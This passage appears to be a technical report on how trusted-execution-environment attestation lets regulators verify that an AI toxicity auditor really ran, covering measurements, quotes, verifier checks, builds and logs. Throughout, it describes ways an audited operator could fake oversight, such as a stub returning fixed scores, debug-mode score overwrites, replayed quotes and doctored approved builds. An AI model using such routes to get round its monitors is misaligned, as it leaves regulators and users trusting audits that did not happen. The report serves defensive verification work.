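# What a trusted execution environment attestation proves about an AI auditor's code

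## What are a trusted execution environment and an AI auditor?

An AI auditor is a program that examines an AI system's traffic, model or data and reports what it finds. Some score every message that users send to a chatbot, while others run a fixed set of safety tests on a model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrator. Developers have begun to run AI auditors inside TEEs because the hardware can sign a statement identifying the software it loaded, which outsiders can check.

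Such a statement is needed because ordinary audit reports are hard to verify. Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot and shows a regulator a report in which every prompt from last month passed a toxicity check. The company owns or rents the machines, installed the checking program and wrote the report. The regulator cannot tell whether the check ran on every prompt, on a tenth of them or on none. Visiting the data centre helps only a little, since the company can swap the software once the inspectors have left, and handing over the raw traffic would expose users' messages. Lucid Computing, whose platform runs AI auditors inside TEEs, writes in *Confidential Computing & TEEs* that without a TEE, "You must trust safety checks are enabled."

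Researchers have built systems to address the same doubt in other settings. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) inside a TEE, so that users can verify the result while the developer keeps the model private. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) puts a public guardrail, a program that filters what an AI agent receives and produces, around a developer's private agent, so that users can check that a given response passed through the guardrail. In both cases the operator may reasonably keep something secret, so publishing everything is rarely an option.

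### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The common function SHA-384 produces 384 bits, whether the input is a one-line prompt or a model of many gigabytes. *Cryptographic hash function*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists two properties that an approved function should have. Nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a hash chosen in advance, or two different inputs with the same hash. So if two copies of an auditor program have the same hash, they are for all practical purposes the same program. A measurement is a hash that the hardware or firmware takes of the software and settings loaded into a TEE.

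A program's fingerprint, or hash, identifies the program but doesn't reveal what it does. The hash becomes useful to someone who has a copy of the approved program, can check that its hash matches, and has either read the program or trusts someone who has.

A digital signature ties a message to whoever holds a certain key. In NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), each signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The signer hashes the message and feeds the hash and the private key into a signing algorithm. The recipient hashes the message again and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature assures the recipient that the claimed signer signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. Both assurances depend on the private key staying secret.

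Neither tool settles the regulator's doubt by itself. The chatbot company could compute the hash of the approved auditor, copy it into the report, sign the report with its own key, and then run some other program or no program at all. The signature would be valid, but it would show only that the company made the statement, which the regulator already knew. The regulator needs a signing key that the company cannot access, linked to a mechanism that records what the machine actually loaded.

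### The host and the isolated part of the machine

The host is the machine around the TEE, including its operating system, hypervisor, storage, network and operator. A hypervisor is software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Cloud companies rent out these virtual machines. According to Intel, the hypervisor and host operating system on an ordinary server have full access to a virtual machine's memory. Whoever controls them could read the prompts an auditor is processing, or overwrite a score before it leaves the machine.

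More software does not cure this. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry group of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, gives the reason: an attacker can get round the protections in any layer of a computer by breaking the layer beneath it. The defence has to start in the silicon. The same document defines a TEE as an environment that provides "a level of assurance" of three properties:

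- **Data confidentiality:** unauthorised parties cannot view data while the TEE is using it.
- **Data integrity:** they cannot add, remove or alter that data.
- **Code integrity:** they cannot add, remove or alter the code that the TEE is running.

The unauthorised parties may include the host's operating system and hypervisor, its administrators, the service provider and the owner of the hardware. TEEs are attractive for audits because the owner, whom computer security normally treats as trusted, is often the party under audit. Confidentiality protects the users whose prompts the auditor reads. The two kinds of integrity are more useful to the regulator, because they stop the company from editing the auditor or its working data in memory.

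Chip makers provide the isolation largely by encrypting memory. In AMD's scheme, each protected virtual machine has its own key, and a separate security processor on the chip manages the keys, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data. With encryption alone, a malicious hypervisor could still replace a page of memory with an old encrypted copy or map one page in place of another. AMD later added integrity protection against these attacks. The host still supplies power, storage and a network connection, and it can switch the auditor off.

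Isolation is of little use to outsiders if they can't tell an isolated auditor from an ordinary one. Many TEEs can therefore produce a quote, a signed statement that contains their measurements and a short field of data chosen by the software inside. Attestation is the process of producing a quote and checking it from outside. The word is used more loosely in AI governance. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* notes that companies also use "attestations" to document the approved use of a model. An "attestation" mentioned in a report may therefore be a hardware quote or a manager's written assurance, which are very different kinds of evidence.

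According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, anyone relying on a TEE must still trust at least two parties: whoever is responsible for the code inside it and the manufacturer of the hardware. For the regulator, these are the auditor's developer and the chip maker. Lucid's slogan for the benefit of TEEs, "you don't need to trust — you can verify", therefore goes too far. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the attestation to be reliable. A TEE shrinks the TCB and can take the chatbot company's administrators out of it, which is a real gain, but it can't eliminate the TCB entirely.

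### One process or a whole virtual machine

TEE products differ in how much they isolate. Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a single application, or part of one, in a compartment called an enclave, which excludes the operating system and the rest of the host. Intel advertises SGX as having the smallest trust boundary among confidential computing technologies, but developers have to write or adapt their programs for it.

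Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) protect an entire virtual machine. An auditor can then run on a standard operating system with its usual libraries, which suits programs built on machine-learning models. However, the trusted computing base (TCB) is larger because it includes that operating system, and a flaw in the operating system can undermine the auditor without any attack on the hardware.

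They also differ in who signs. According to *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), an SEV-SNP processor signs with a key derived from a secret unique to that chip, and AMD certifies the key. The cloud provider that runs the server plays no part in signing.

A Nitro enclave, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a separate virtual machine split off from one that a customer already rents. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* explains that it has no permanent storage, no external network and no way to log in, and that even the administrator of the customer's own machine cannot reach the data inside. Nitro Enclaves run on Intel, AMD and Amazon's own Graviton processors, but neither Intel nor AMD signs the quote. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* explains that Amazon's hypervisor produces the quote and a certificate system run by AWS signs it.

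Lucid supports all four products and tells its customers that they offer similar guarantees and differ in implementation details. But for an audit, it matters who signs the quote. AWS signs Nitro quotes, so if the chatbot company rents its servers from AWS, the signer is at least a separate business with its own reputation to protect. That separation would be lost if Amazon were the company under audit, because Amazon would be signing the quote for its own system.

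### Attester, verifier and relying party

Engineers usually describe attestation in the vocabulary of Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, better known as RFC 9334. People often call it a standard, but the Internet Engineering Task Force published it as an informational document, outside its standards track. It defines three main roles:

| Role | What it does | In the chatbot case |
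|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The TEE that runs the auditor |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | A service that checks quotes |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make its own decision | The regulator |

The verifier compares the measurements in a quote with reference values, which are the measurements it expects for approved programs. The relying party then applies its own policy to the verifier's result. One organisation can fill more than one role, so a regulator with enough technical staff could run the verifier itself.

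Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver the result. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result back and shows it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier of its choice. Lucid follows the passport model. Its own verifier checks the hardware quote and issues what the company calls an AI Passport. A regulator who accepts the passport without checking the quote is trusting Lucid's verifier as well as the chip maker and the auditor's developer.

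RFC 9334 also distinguishes trust, which is a choice, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system. A verifier can report on the system's trustworthiness, but the regulator still has to choose whether to trust it.

Here, "claim" always means a finding reported by an AI auditor, as it does in Lucid. RFC 9334 uses the word more broadly for any piece of asserted information, including a measurement.

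### A toxicity score of 0.12

Lucid's *ClaimsAuditor Interface Specification* (February 2026) contains an example that this report uses throughout. A toxicity auditor receives a user's prompt and returns the claim `toxic_content = 0.12`, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (toxic). The claim comes with scores for separate categories (0.05 for threats, 0.08 for insults and 0.03 for obscenity), a timestamp and a confidence of 0.95. These numbers are sample values from the documentation. By default the score comes from toxic-bert, a text classifier far smaller than the language models behind chatbots, but the customer can choose another model.

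The auditor passes its claim to a gateway, the program that stands between users and the AI system. The gateway collects the claims of all the auditors and applies one policy to allow or deny the request. It then bundles the claims and the decision into a single record, which is signed on behalf of all the auditors. The reader, who may be a regulator, a customer or a human auditor, receives that record and has to decide how much to trust the 0.12.

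Very little in the claim helps with that decision. Lucid's format has fields for a name, type, value, extra details, time and confidence level, but no dedicated field for the auditor's measurement, the model behind the score or the prompt the auditor scored. Lucid also offers a mock mode for developers without TEE hardware, in which ordinary software keys imitate the attestation. An auditor in mock mode could return an identical claim, including the 0.12, and Lucid warns that this mode gives no security guarantee.

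The reader's doubt about the number breaks down into four questions.

1. **Which program was loaded?** The company may have replaced the toxicity auditor with a few lines of code that return 0.12 for every prompt.
2. **With what settings and model?** The right program can give a different score if someone has pointed it at a weaker classifier.
3. **Did it produce this output?** The genuine auditor may be running while the 0.12 in the record belongs to some other prompt, or comes from someone who typed it in.
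4. **Is the output right?** The genuine auditor, properly configured, may have scored a vicious prompt at 0.12 because the classifier missed the insult.

Attestation most directly provides evidence about which program was loaded. Whether it also covers the settings, the model and the individual output depends on what the designers chose to measure and sign. It does not show that the score is accurate. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that a TEE will faithfully execute whatever code it is given, including an AI agent that an attacker has hijacked with instructions hidden in its input. Similarly, a TEE can protect a bad classifier from tampering, but the classifier will still give the vicious prompt a score of 0.12.

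## How does attestation establish which software was loaded?

Suppose the chatbot company starts the toxicity auditor in a protected virtual machine on a server with an AMD processor. The company's own hypervisor has to copy the program into memory, because a virtual machine cannot load anything before it starts. Although the company under audit therefore loads the program, firmware on the chip's security processor measures it by hashing each piece of memory as the hypervisor supplies it, before any of it runs.

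### The launch measurement

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) sets out the procedure. The hypervisor opens a launch, and the firmware sets a running hash, the launch digest, to zero. The hypervisor then adds memory to the new virtual machine, and for every page of 4 kilobytes the firmware computes

new digest = SHA-384(old digest ‖ SHA-384(page contents) ‖ page type, permissions and address)

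where ‖ joins values end to end. When the hypervisor closes the launch, the firmware stores the final digest as the machine's measurement. Only then can the hypervisor run the machine.

Each digest feeds into the next, so changing one byte of one page changes every later digest. Loading the right pages at the wrong addresses would also change the measurement. If the hypervisor uses 2-megabyte pages, the firmware still hashes them in 4-kilobyte pieces, so page size doesn't affect the measurement.

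By design, the digest omits the contents of any page the hypervisor adds as "unmeasured". The firmware puts zeros in the formula where the hash of the contents would go, but still includes the page's type and address. A verifier can therefore establish that the machine started with an unmeasured page at a certain address, but not what the page contained. The auditor's developer should treat anything in that page as untrusted input.

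AMD also lets the auditor's developer move part of the check to launch. The developer signs a small file, the identity block, that contains the expected digest. The hypervisor passes the file to the firmware, which compares the expected digest with the one it computed. Later quotes contain a hash of the developer's public key. The identity block is optional and the hypervisor supplies it, so a verifier that wants this protection has to check the quote for the key's hash.

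### Extending a register

A launch measurement covers what the hypervisor put in memory before the virtual machine started. Many virtual machines start with only a small piece of firmware, which loads an operating-system kernel from disk. The kernel then loads the auditor. Intel TDX has four extra registers for recording these later stages. The Linux kernel documentation (2025) describes TDX's launch measurement as read-only and these registers as extendable at run time.

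Software inside the virtual machine cannot write a value of its choice into such a register. It can only extend it:

new = H(old ‖ H(component))

H is SHA-384 here, and the firmware code that Intel wrote for this operation accepts exactly 48 bytes, the length of one SHA-384 hash.

In a simple example, a boot has one register and three components: the boot firmware (hash f), the kernel (hash k) and the toxicity auditor (hash a). The register starts at zero and is updated with each component's hash before that component runs. The table compares the approved boot with one where the company has replaced the auditor with a program that always returns 0.12, and with another where it has replaced the kernel.

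| After loading | Approved boot | Different auditor | Different kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | X = H(0 ‖ f) | X | X |
| Kernel | Y = H(X ‖ k) | Y | Y′ = H(X ‖ k′) |
| Auditor | Z = H(Y ‖ a) | H(Y ‖ a′) | H(Y′ ‖ a) |

The verifier expects Z, but neither altered boot produces it, even though the auditor in the last column is genuine. The value also depends on the loading order, so loading the auditor before the kernel gives H(H(X ‖ a) ‖ k) instead of Z.

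The company could not feasibly repair the register afterwards. It would need a value v for which H(Y′ ‖ v) equals Z. If the hash function is sound, the only way to find one is to guess, which would take about 2³⁸⁴ attempts. A dishonest developer could instead write many versions of a harmless auditor and a harmful one until a harmless version and a harmful version share a hash. That would take about 2¹⁹² attempts, which is far fewer but still infeasible.

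Each component hashes the next one and extends the register with that hash before handing over control, so every component is recorded before it runs. Suppose the company's altered kernel loads the fake auditor but extends the register with a, the hash of the genuine one. The boot firmware has already recorded k′, so the register ends at H(Y′ ‖ a) and the deception fails. This protection depends on a first measurement that no software in the chain can influence, which the launch measurement provides.

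A wrong final value doesn't show which component changed, so systems usually keep a log of the individual hashes as well as the register. The log needs no separate protection, because the verifier can repeat the extensions from the log and reject the log if the result differs from the signed register value.

A register records only what the software in the chain extends it with, so what the registers cover depends on the system's designers. If the approved kernel doesn't hash the programs it starts, no register records the auditor. Phala, a company that rents out TEEs, for example, uses TDX's launch measurement for the initial state of the operating system, the first three registers for the rest of the boot and the last one for the customer's application.

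AMD's quote has no extendable registers, and its measurement stays fixed after launch, so designers cover the later stages in other ways. Secret Network's *AMD SEV-SNP attestation report key fields* describes a measurement that covers the firmware, the kernel and its command line, the file systems, and the file that lists the application's containers. Other AMD systems add a virtual TPM, a software version of an older kind of security chip, which has extendable registers.

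### Where each platform puts the information

Vendors use different names for similar fields. AWS calls its measurements platform configuration registers (PCRs), a term from older security chips. PCR0 covers the enclave's whole image file, PCR1 the kernel and boot files, and PCR2 the application.

| Content of the quote | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AWS Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software at launch | MRTD | MEASUREMENT | PCR0, PCR1, PCR2 |
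| Components recorded later | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | No field | Further PCRs |
| Data from the software inside | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes | Fields for a nonce, a public key and other data |
| Firmware version | TEE_TCB_SVN | CURRENT_TCB, REPORTED_TCB | No field |
| Debug setting | TDATTRIBUTES | POLICY | PCRs contain only zeros in debug mode |

A table in Lucid's *Independent Attestation Verification* could mislead a verifier because it pairs AMD's REPORT_DATA with Intel's RTMR registers and labels both "Runtime measurement". In AMD's specification, the software inside the virtual machine supplies all 64 bytes of REPORT_DATA, and the firmware copies them into the quote without interpreting them, so the field is not a measurement. Elsewhere, the guide correctly treats it as the place for a nonce or an AI agent's identity.

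If a verifier took Lucid's table literally and compared REPORT_DATA with a list of approved hashes, a fake auditor could pass by writing the genuine auditor's hash into the field, and the processor would sign it. The signature does establish that the 64 bytes came from the software that MEASUREMENT identifies. A verifier should therefore check MEASUREMENT first, then trust REPORT_DATA as much as it trusts that software. A later section covers how designers use the field to bind an auditor's outputs.

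The hypervisor chooses the contents of AMD's HOST_DATA field, which Lucid's table lists as "Configuration", at launch and cannot change them later. The field is therefore useful only to a verifier that already has an expected value for it.

### From the signature to the chip maker

Once the auditor is running, it can request a quote at any time. On an AMD machine, it sends its 64 bytes to the firmware over a channel encrypted with keys that the firmware placed in the virtual machine's memory during launch. The hypervisor carries these messages and can drop them, but it cannot read them, and any alteration would be detected. The firmware combines the 64 bytes with the measurement, the firmware version and the debug setting, and signs the result.

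A signature is useful only if the verifier knows whose key made it. The verifier can establish this through a chain of certificates, each a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain holder. AMD uses its root key to sign a certificate for an intermediate key, then uses the intermediate key to sign a certificate for the individual chip's key, the VCEK. Lucid's guide shows how anyone can download these certificates from AMD and check each link in the chain with ordinary cryptographic tools.

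Intel's chain has more links. Intel certifies a key for each platform. That key authenticates the quoting enclave, a small Intel program, and the quoting enclave generates the key that signs the quote. Intel's verification library has a separate error code for a failure at each link.

The verifier has to get the root certificate from the chip maker, not from whoever sent the quote. A root certificate is signed with its own key, so the chatbot company could create a root, an intermediate key and a "chip" key in a few minutes, and every signature connecting them would be valid.

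AMD also lets cloud providers use a signing key called the VLEK in place of the chip's own key. AMD derives the VLEK from a secret seed it keeps for each enrolled provider, and the provider loads the key onto its servers. The certificate then links AMD to a provider's key instead of a single chip's. A field in the quote shows which kind of key signed it, so a verifier can reject quotes signed by either kind.

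The chain also depends on the firmware version, because AMD mixes the firmware's version numbers into the VCEK, so a firmware update changes the key. The company's hypervisor can set the reported version lower than the installed one, which gives customers time to fetch the new certificate, but the firmware never reports a version higher than the installed one.

### The verifier's checks

Published lists of attestation checks differ in length. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) gives three: the signature chain, the measurement and the nonce. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* adds the version of the trusted computing base (TCB). *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies, also requires evidence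 that debugging is off. The longer list is safer, for reasons given below.

The verifier begins by generating a nonce and sending it to the auditor, which puts it in the report data and requests a quote. When the quote arrives, the verifier does the following and rejects the quote at the first failure:

1. Verify the signature, follow the certificates to the maker's root, and look up every key in a current revocation list.
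2. Compare the firmware version with the minimum that the policy allows.
3. Confirm that debug mode is off.
4. Compare each required measurement with its reference value.
5. Confirm that the report data contains the nonce.

If the verifier doesn't check a quote's signature, the company could forge the quote by typing the approved measurement into a file. If the verifier checks the signature but not the certificate chain, the company can sign with its own key, much as Lucid's mock mode does for developers. AMD also allows the hypervisor to turn signing off, which fills the quote's signature field with zeros. Verification software has to treat those zeros as a failed check, not as a missing optional field.

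Chip makers publish revocation lists to withdraw keys they no longer trust, for example after someone has extracted one from a chip. A verifier that skips the list will keep accepting quotes signed with the stolen key, and one that uses an old list will miss recent withdrawals. It is easy to use an old list by accident with Intel's library, because an expired list does not by itself cause an error. Under Intel's strict policy, the caller has to supply a trusted current time and separately check whether the function succeeded, whether anything had expired, and what the verdict on the quote was.

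A chip with outdated firmware still produces valid signatures. If the old version has a known flaw, the company may be able to use it to read or change the auditor's memory, and the quote will still look normal. Intel's library rejects a quote with an invalid signature or a revoked key, but lets the verifier decide whether to accept one marked "out of date". Some latitude is reasonable because a cloud provider can't patch every server on the day a fix appears. But a regulator who sees only "verified" won't know how much latitude the verifier allowed.

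One of Intel's attestation results covers firmware that a provider updates while the virtual machine keeps running. The firmware is current, but the machine started under an older version. Intel advises relaunching the machine because an attacker could have exploited the old flaw before the update. The verifier has to decide whether that risk matters, and it probably does for an auditor whose findings go back to the day of launch.

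The verification library can itself have faults. In August, Intel (2026) issued an advisory and updates for a medium-severity flaw that could leave a customer with too little detail to verify a platform's security. The verification software is therefore part of the trusted computing base (TCB) too.

TEE makers provide a debug mode so that developers can look inside their own programs. On AMD's processors, if a virtual machine allows debugging, the hypervisor can decrypt the machine's memory and write encrypted data back into it. The company could wait until the genuine auditor had scored an abusive prompt at 0.85, then overwrite the score with 0.12. The launch digest would not show that debugging was allowed, because its formula includes the memory pages but not the debug setting. A verifier that made only Bicakci's three checks would accept such a machine.

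The same policy field shows whether the virtual machine is allowed to have a migration agent, a second protected machine that can help move the first to another server. AMD counts the agent as part of the TCB and advises verifiers to check the agent's quote too.

A verifier that doesn't compare the measurement with an expected value learns only that some program is running in a real TEE. A few lines of code that return 0.12 for every prompt would pass. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, since a routine update also changes the measurement, and Lucid's guide suggests verifying against the correct expected value. That advice is sound only if the new value comes from someone who has examined the new program, a problem discussed in the next section.

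A quote remains valid for as long as its certificates do, so the company could run the approved auditor for one afternoon, shut it down and show the same quote for months. Requiring each quote to contain a fresh random number, called a nonce, prevents this. With a 256-bit nonce, the chance that a given old quote contains the right value is one in 2²⁵⁶.

AMD's specification describes a feature that gives verifiers another reason to insist on the nonce. On firmware that supports it, the hypervisor can request a quote about a virtual machine without involving the machine. The signature is genuine and the measurement is correct, but the firmware fills the report data with zeros. The company could therefore obtain a fresh, valid quote even if the auditor inside had crashed. A verifier that checks for its nonce will reject that quote.

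Auditors that run a large classifier on a graphics processor need a second quote, signed by that processor's maker. Spina and colleagues require that the verifier can derive the graphics processor's nonce and the main processor's nonce from the same inputs. Otherwise the company could pair a quote from the auditor's machine with one from a graphics processor elsewhere. They also reject the entire machine if any of its graphics processors fails attestation.

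A nonce shows that the quote is recent, not that the software was loaded recently. If the verifier sends a nonce at 10:00:00 and receives the quote at 10:00:02, the firmware signed the quote within those two seconds, but the measurement inside may date from a launch three weeks earlier. Requesting a new quote from an AMD machine every minute returns the same MEASUREMENT each time, because the firmware does not hash the memory again. Spina and colleagues criticise current practice because a program that passes at boot may load unauthorised code later. They propose checking the running kernel and application repeatedly, every 60 seconds by default, but these checks rely on monitoring software inside the TEE and go well beyond what the chip measures.

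### Checking the quote or accepting a verifier's result

The regulator can have its own staff check the quote (the background-check model in RFC 9334) or accept a signed result from someone else's verifier (the passport model). Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documents a service that uses both models. Cohere runs language models in TEEs for its customers, and each customer installs a small proxy program that checks the TEE before sending any data.

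When the TEE runs on an AMD processor, the proxy sends a nonce, receives the raw quote and checks it on the customer's machine. It uses an outside verifier only for the graphics processor, whose evidence goes through an NVIDIA service. When the TEE runs on an Intel processor, the Intel Trust Authority service checks the quote and issues a signed token. The proxy then verifies the token's signature and confirms that the measurements match the approved policy. In both cases, the proxy refuses the connection if the check fails.

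The regulator has fewer parties to trust if it checks the attestation itself. With a token, as with Lucid's passport, it also depends on whoever runs the verifier. Spina and colleagues distinguish between verifiers run by the cloud provider and those run by the chip maker, and argue that no arrangement is best for everyone. That is fair in general, but in an audit, a signed result from a verifier run by the audited company is worth little more than that company's written assurance. A token from the chip maker is less troubling, because the regulator has to trust the chip maker's hardware anyway.

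Intel tries to reduce how much customers must still trust the verifier by attesting it too. According to Cohere, a customer can submit a token to Intel and receive quotes from SGX enclaves showing that the services behind the token ran unmodified code. This helps against a rogue employee at the verification service, but not against Intel itself, which makes the chips, runs the service and certifies the keys.

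The two routes also differ in who can judge freshness. A regulator that chose the nonce can check the quote against it. With a token, the verifier chose the nonce, so the regulator relies on the verifier's clock and a short expiry time. Cohere's tokens last only a few minutes for this reason.

A token may also not show how strict the check was. Two verifiers might both issue a "pass" even if only one accepts outdated firmware. Cohere's Intel tokens therefore include the name and hash of the policy that Intel applied. The IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft format for such tokens, has fields for the launch measurement, the registers and a nonce, so a relying party can compare the measurements with its own reference values even if someone else checked the signature. Such a token seems a sensible compromise for a regulator without the staff to run a verifier.

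Lucid issues passports, but their holders can also download the underlying quotes and check the signatures against the chip makers' certificates without relying on Lucid's verifier. The guide overstates what this check proves by including freshness. A regulator who downloads last month's quote did not choose its nonce, so they cannot tell from the quote alone when the processor signed it. They would still have to rely on Lucid's records for the date of the toxicity score of 0.12, unless they or another party they trust had supplied the nonce at the time.

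### What follows from a pass

If the regulator sent its own nonce and the quote passed all five checks, it can conclude that, between sending the nonce and receiving the quote, there was a TEE whose launch had produced the approved measurement, with debugging off and acceptable firmware. It can also conclude that the TEE was on a machine holding a signing key that the maker had certified and not revoked. This doesn't prove that the machine is genuine, because a thief who has extracted a key from a chip can sign false quotes with it. If the reference value belongs to the toxicity auditor, the regulator has good evidence that this machine loaded the toxicity auditor at launch, some time before the quote arrived.

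## What can change the auditor's behaviour without changing its measurement?

A matching measurement helps the regulator only if somebody knows what the program does and the measurement covers everything that affects the auditor's scores. Otherwise, the chatbot company could get a doctored auditor onto the list of approved programs, or run the genuine auditor with unmeasured settings that make it miss most abuse.

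### Who publishes the reference value

The regulator has to get the reference value from someone it trusts. If the chatbot company supplies it, the check is worthless, because the company could measure a program that always returns 0.12 and publish that measurement as the reference value. The auditor's developer is a better source, although the company may be its customer.

The toxicity auditor's developer could unknowingly publish the measurement of a tampered program, because people review source code but the TEE measures the compiled program, which few people can read. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) describes two attacks that exploited this gap. In 2020, attackers broke into a build server at the software company SolarWinds and added their own code to its updates without changing the source code. In 2024, an attacker hid a malicious file in the release package of XZ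 Utils, a widely used compression tool. The file was not in the project's public repository, so anyone who read only the repository would have missed it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide for running AI models in TEEs, adds that whoever controls the build can insert functions the other parties never see. It suggests that the other parties rebuild the program themselves, use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, or rely on a third party that has published a build with this kind of evidence.

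### Rebuilding the program

A program has a reproducible build if compiling the same source always produces an identical file. The regulator's staff, or a university they trust, can then download the auditor's source, compile it and calculate the measurement that a TEE would record. For an AMD machine, they would apply the launch formula from the previous section to every page of the result. If their measurement matches the published reference value, that value corresponds to the source code they compiled. This check requires every stage to be reproducible, including the packaging of the container and of the final machine image.

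Ordinary builds seldom meet this standard. Build tools insert timestamps, record the folder they ran in, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Digital signatures inside an image also tend to differ between builds, because most signing methods use a random number. According to Hugenroth and colleagues, the Linux distribution Debian took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of its packages that nobody could reproduce fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release, and the remaining ones are probably the hardest to fix. A toxicity auditor that relies on a machine-learning library inherits the problem from every package the library uses.

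Reproducibility also protects nobody unless someone independent rebuilds the program and compares the results. That person needs the source code, which a commercial developer may not want to share. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor written into the source, because the rebuilt program will contain it too.

### Attestable builds

For software that nobody can rebuild identically, Hugenroth and colleagues, who work in Cambridge and Linz, propose compiling it inside a TEE. The hardware then signs a statement of which source went in and which program came out. The procedure has six steps:

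1. A build server starts a TEE from an open-source image with a known measurement. A small program in the image, the enclave client, opens a sandbox, which is a restricted compartment for untrusted code.
2. Software in the sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and reports their hash to the enclave client.
3. The enclave client stores this hash and refuses any later replacement. Only then does the build start.
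4. When the build ends, the sandbox reports the hash of the finished program.
5. The enclave client requests a quote containing the image's measurement, the source hash and the program's hash.
6. The build service publishes the quote in a public log, where anyone who downloads the program can look it up.

The sandbox is necessary because build instructions are programs and can run almost any command once the launch measurement is complete. Without a sandbox, a malicious build script could take over the enclave client and replace the source hash with the hash of harmless code. Even inside the sandbox, the script can report a false hash for the finished program, but the recipient would find the mismatch when comparing that hash with the file they received.

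The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves. Hugenroth and colleagues used it to build five of the Debian packages that remain unreproducible, along with the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and several smaller programs. Building them all in sequence took 1 hour 22 minutes in a sandbox on an ordinary server and 1 hour 34 minutes in the TEE, which is 14% longer. A hardened sandbox raised the time to 2 hours 14 minutes, or 62% longer (the paper's introduction gives "up to 68%"). Starting the TEE added 42 seconds on average, which a build service could reduce by keeping some TEEs ready. The startup delay would matter for a small program built many times a day, but would matter little for an auditor with a new release every week.

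With an attestable build, the regulator would still have to trust the maker of the build server's TEE, the build image and the compiler inside it. Hugenroth and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, but the proof assumes that the TEE itself is sound. If attackers extracted the signing keys for one kind of TEE, developers would have to revoke all programs built on it and rebuild them elsewhere. The researchers therefore recommend producing the first build image reproducibly. Where a program has a reproducible build, they also suggest running that build in TEEs from several manufacturers. If the results match, the regulator can rely on them as long as at least one manufacturer is trustworthy, even without knowing which.

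The method's main advantage for AI auditors may be that it works with closed-source code. A human auditor could read the toxicity auditor's code under a confidentiality agreement and publish the hash of the version they read. The regulator could then connect that review to the running program without seeing the code.

### Public logs of approved versions

A developer could publish an honest auditor but quietly approve a second, weaker version for the chatbot company. Both measurements would be genuinely approved. A transparency log, which is a public list of approved measurements that the operator can only add to, makes this harder to hide. The verifier rejects any measurement that comes without proof that it is in the log, so the weaker version would either fail the check or be listed publicly, where anyone could question it.

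The log does not prevent a bad approval, and it deters one only if somebody watches the entries and can obtain the program behind each one. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. Changing an old entry would change that final hash. A short proof can show that the tree contains a given entry, and another can show that today's tree extends yesterday's. Independent witnesses compare the final hashes to detect whether the operator has shown different trees to different people.

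WhatsApp's Private Processing has a simpler log. The service runs AI models in TEEs for tasks such as summarising messages, and is meant to prevent WhatsApp's owner, Meta, from reading them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs and timestamps each approved measurement, and the WhatsApp app connects only to TEEs whose measurements Cloudflare has signed.

Hess, Hussain and colleagues at the security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (2025) that nothing cryptographic links one signed entry in this log to the next, so Cloudflare could show two researchers different histories. The researchers would discover this only by comparing every entry. The reviewers suggested including the hash of the log so far in each new entry. Meta replied that cheating would require two separate companies to cooperate. Meta's *Private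 Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), updated in October 2026, still describes a simple log without a Merkle tree.

Verifiers also have to check which log an entry comes from and how old it is. At the time of the review, the WhatsApp app checked neither, so it would have accepted an entry from a test log that nobody monitored, or an old version with a known flaw. The app now accepts only named logs, and approvals of machine images expire after three weeks. Meta also publishes a list of revoked versions every three hours.

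A log is much less useful if outsiders can't see the quotes. For its Private AI Compute service, Google publishes hashes of its server programs before they handle any traffic. At the time of the security firm NCC Group's review, Google was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Until it does, outsiders can see which programs Google has listed but can't confirm which ones it is running. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), which reports the review, found strong protection against a rogue employee but concluded that Google as a whole could still authorise a modified system, which is the risk that would worry a regulator auditing Google.

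### Settings, weights and prompts

Even if the reference value is sound and the regulator has read the source code, the same auditor can give different scores, because its behaviour also depends on material that may arrive after the measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making the program in the TEE a general-purpose loader that can run many models. This saves developers from rebuilding the program for each model, but the measurement then doesn't identify the model.

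The table shows where an auditor like Lucid's can behave differently while its measurement stays the same, and what would close each gap. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training.

| Input | Example | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Gateway address, time limit for requests | Measure them, or accept only a short list of harmless values |
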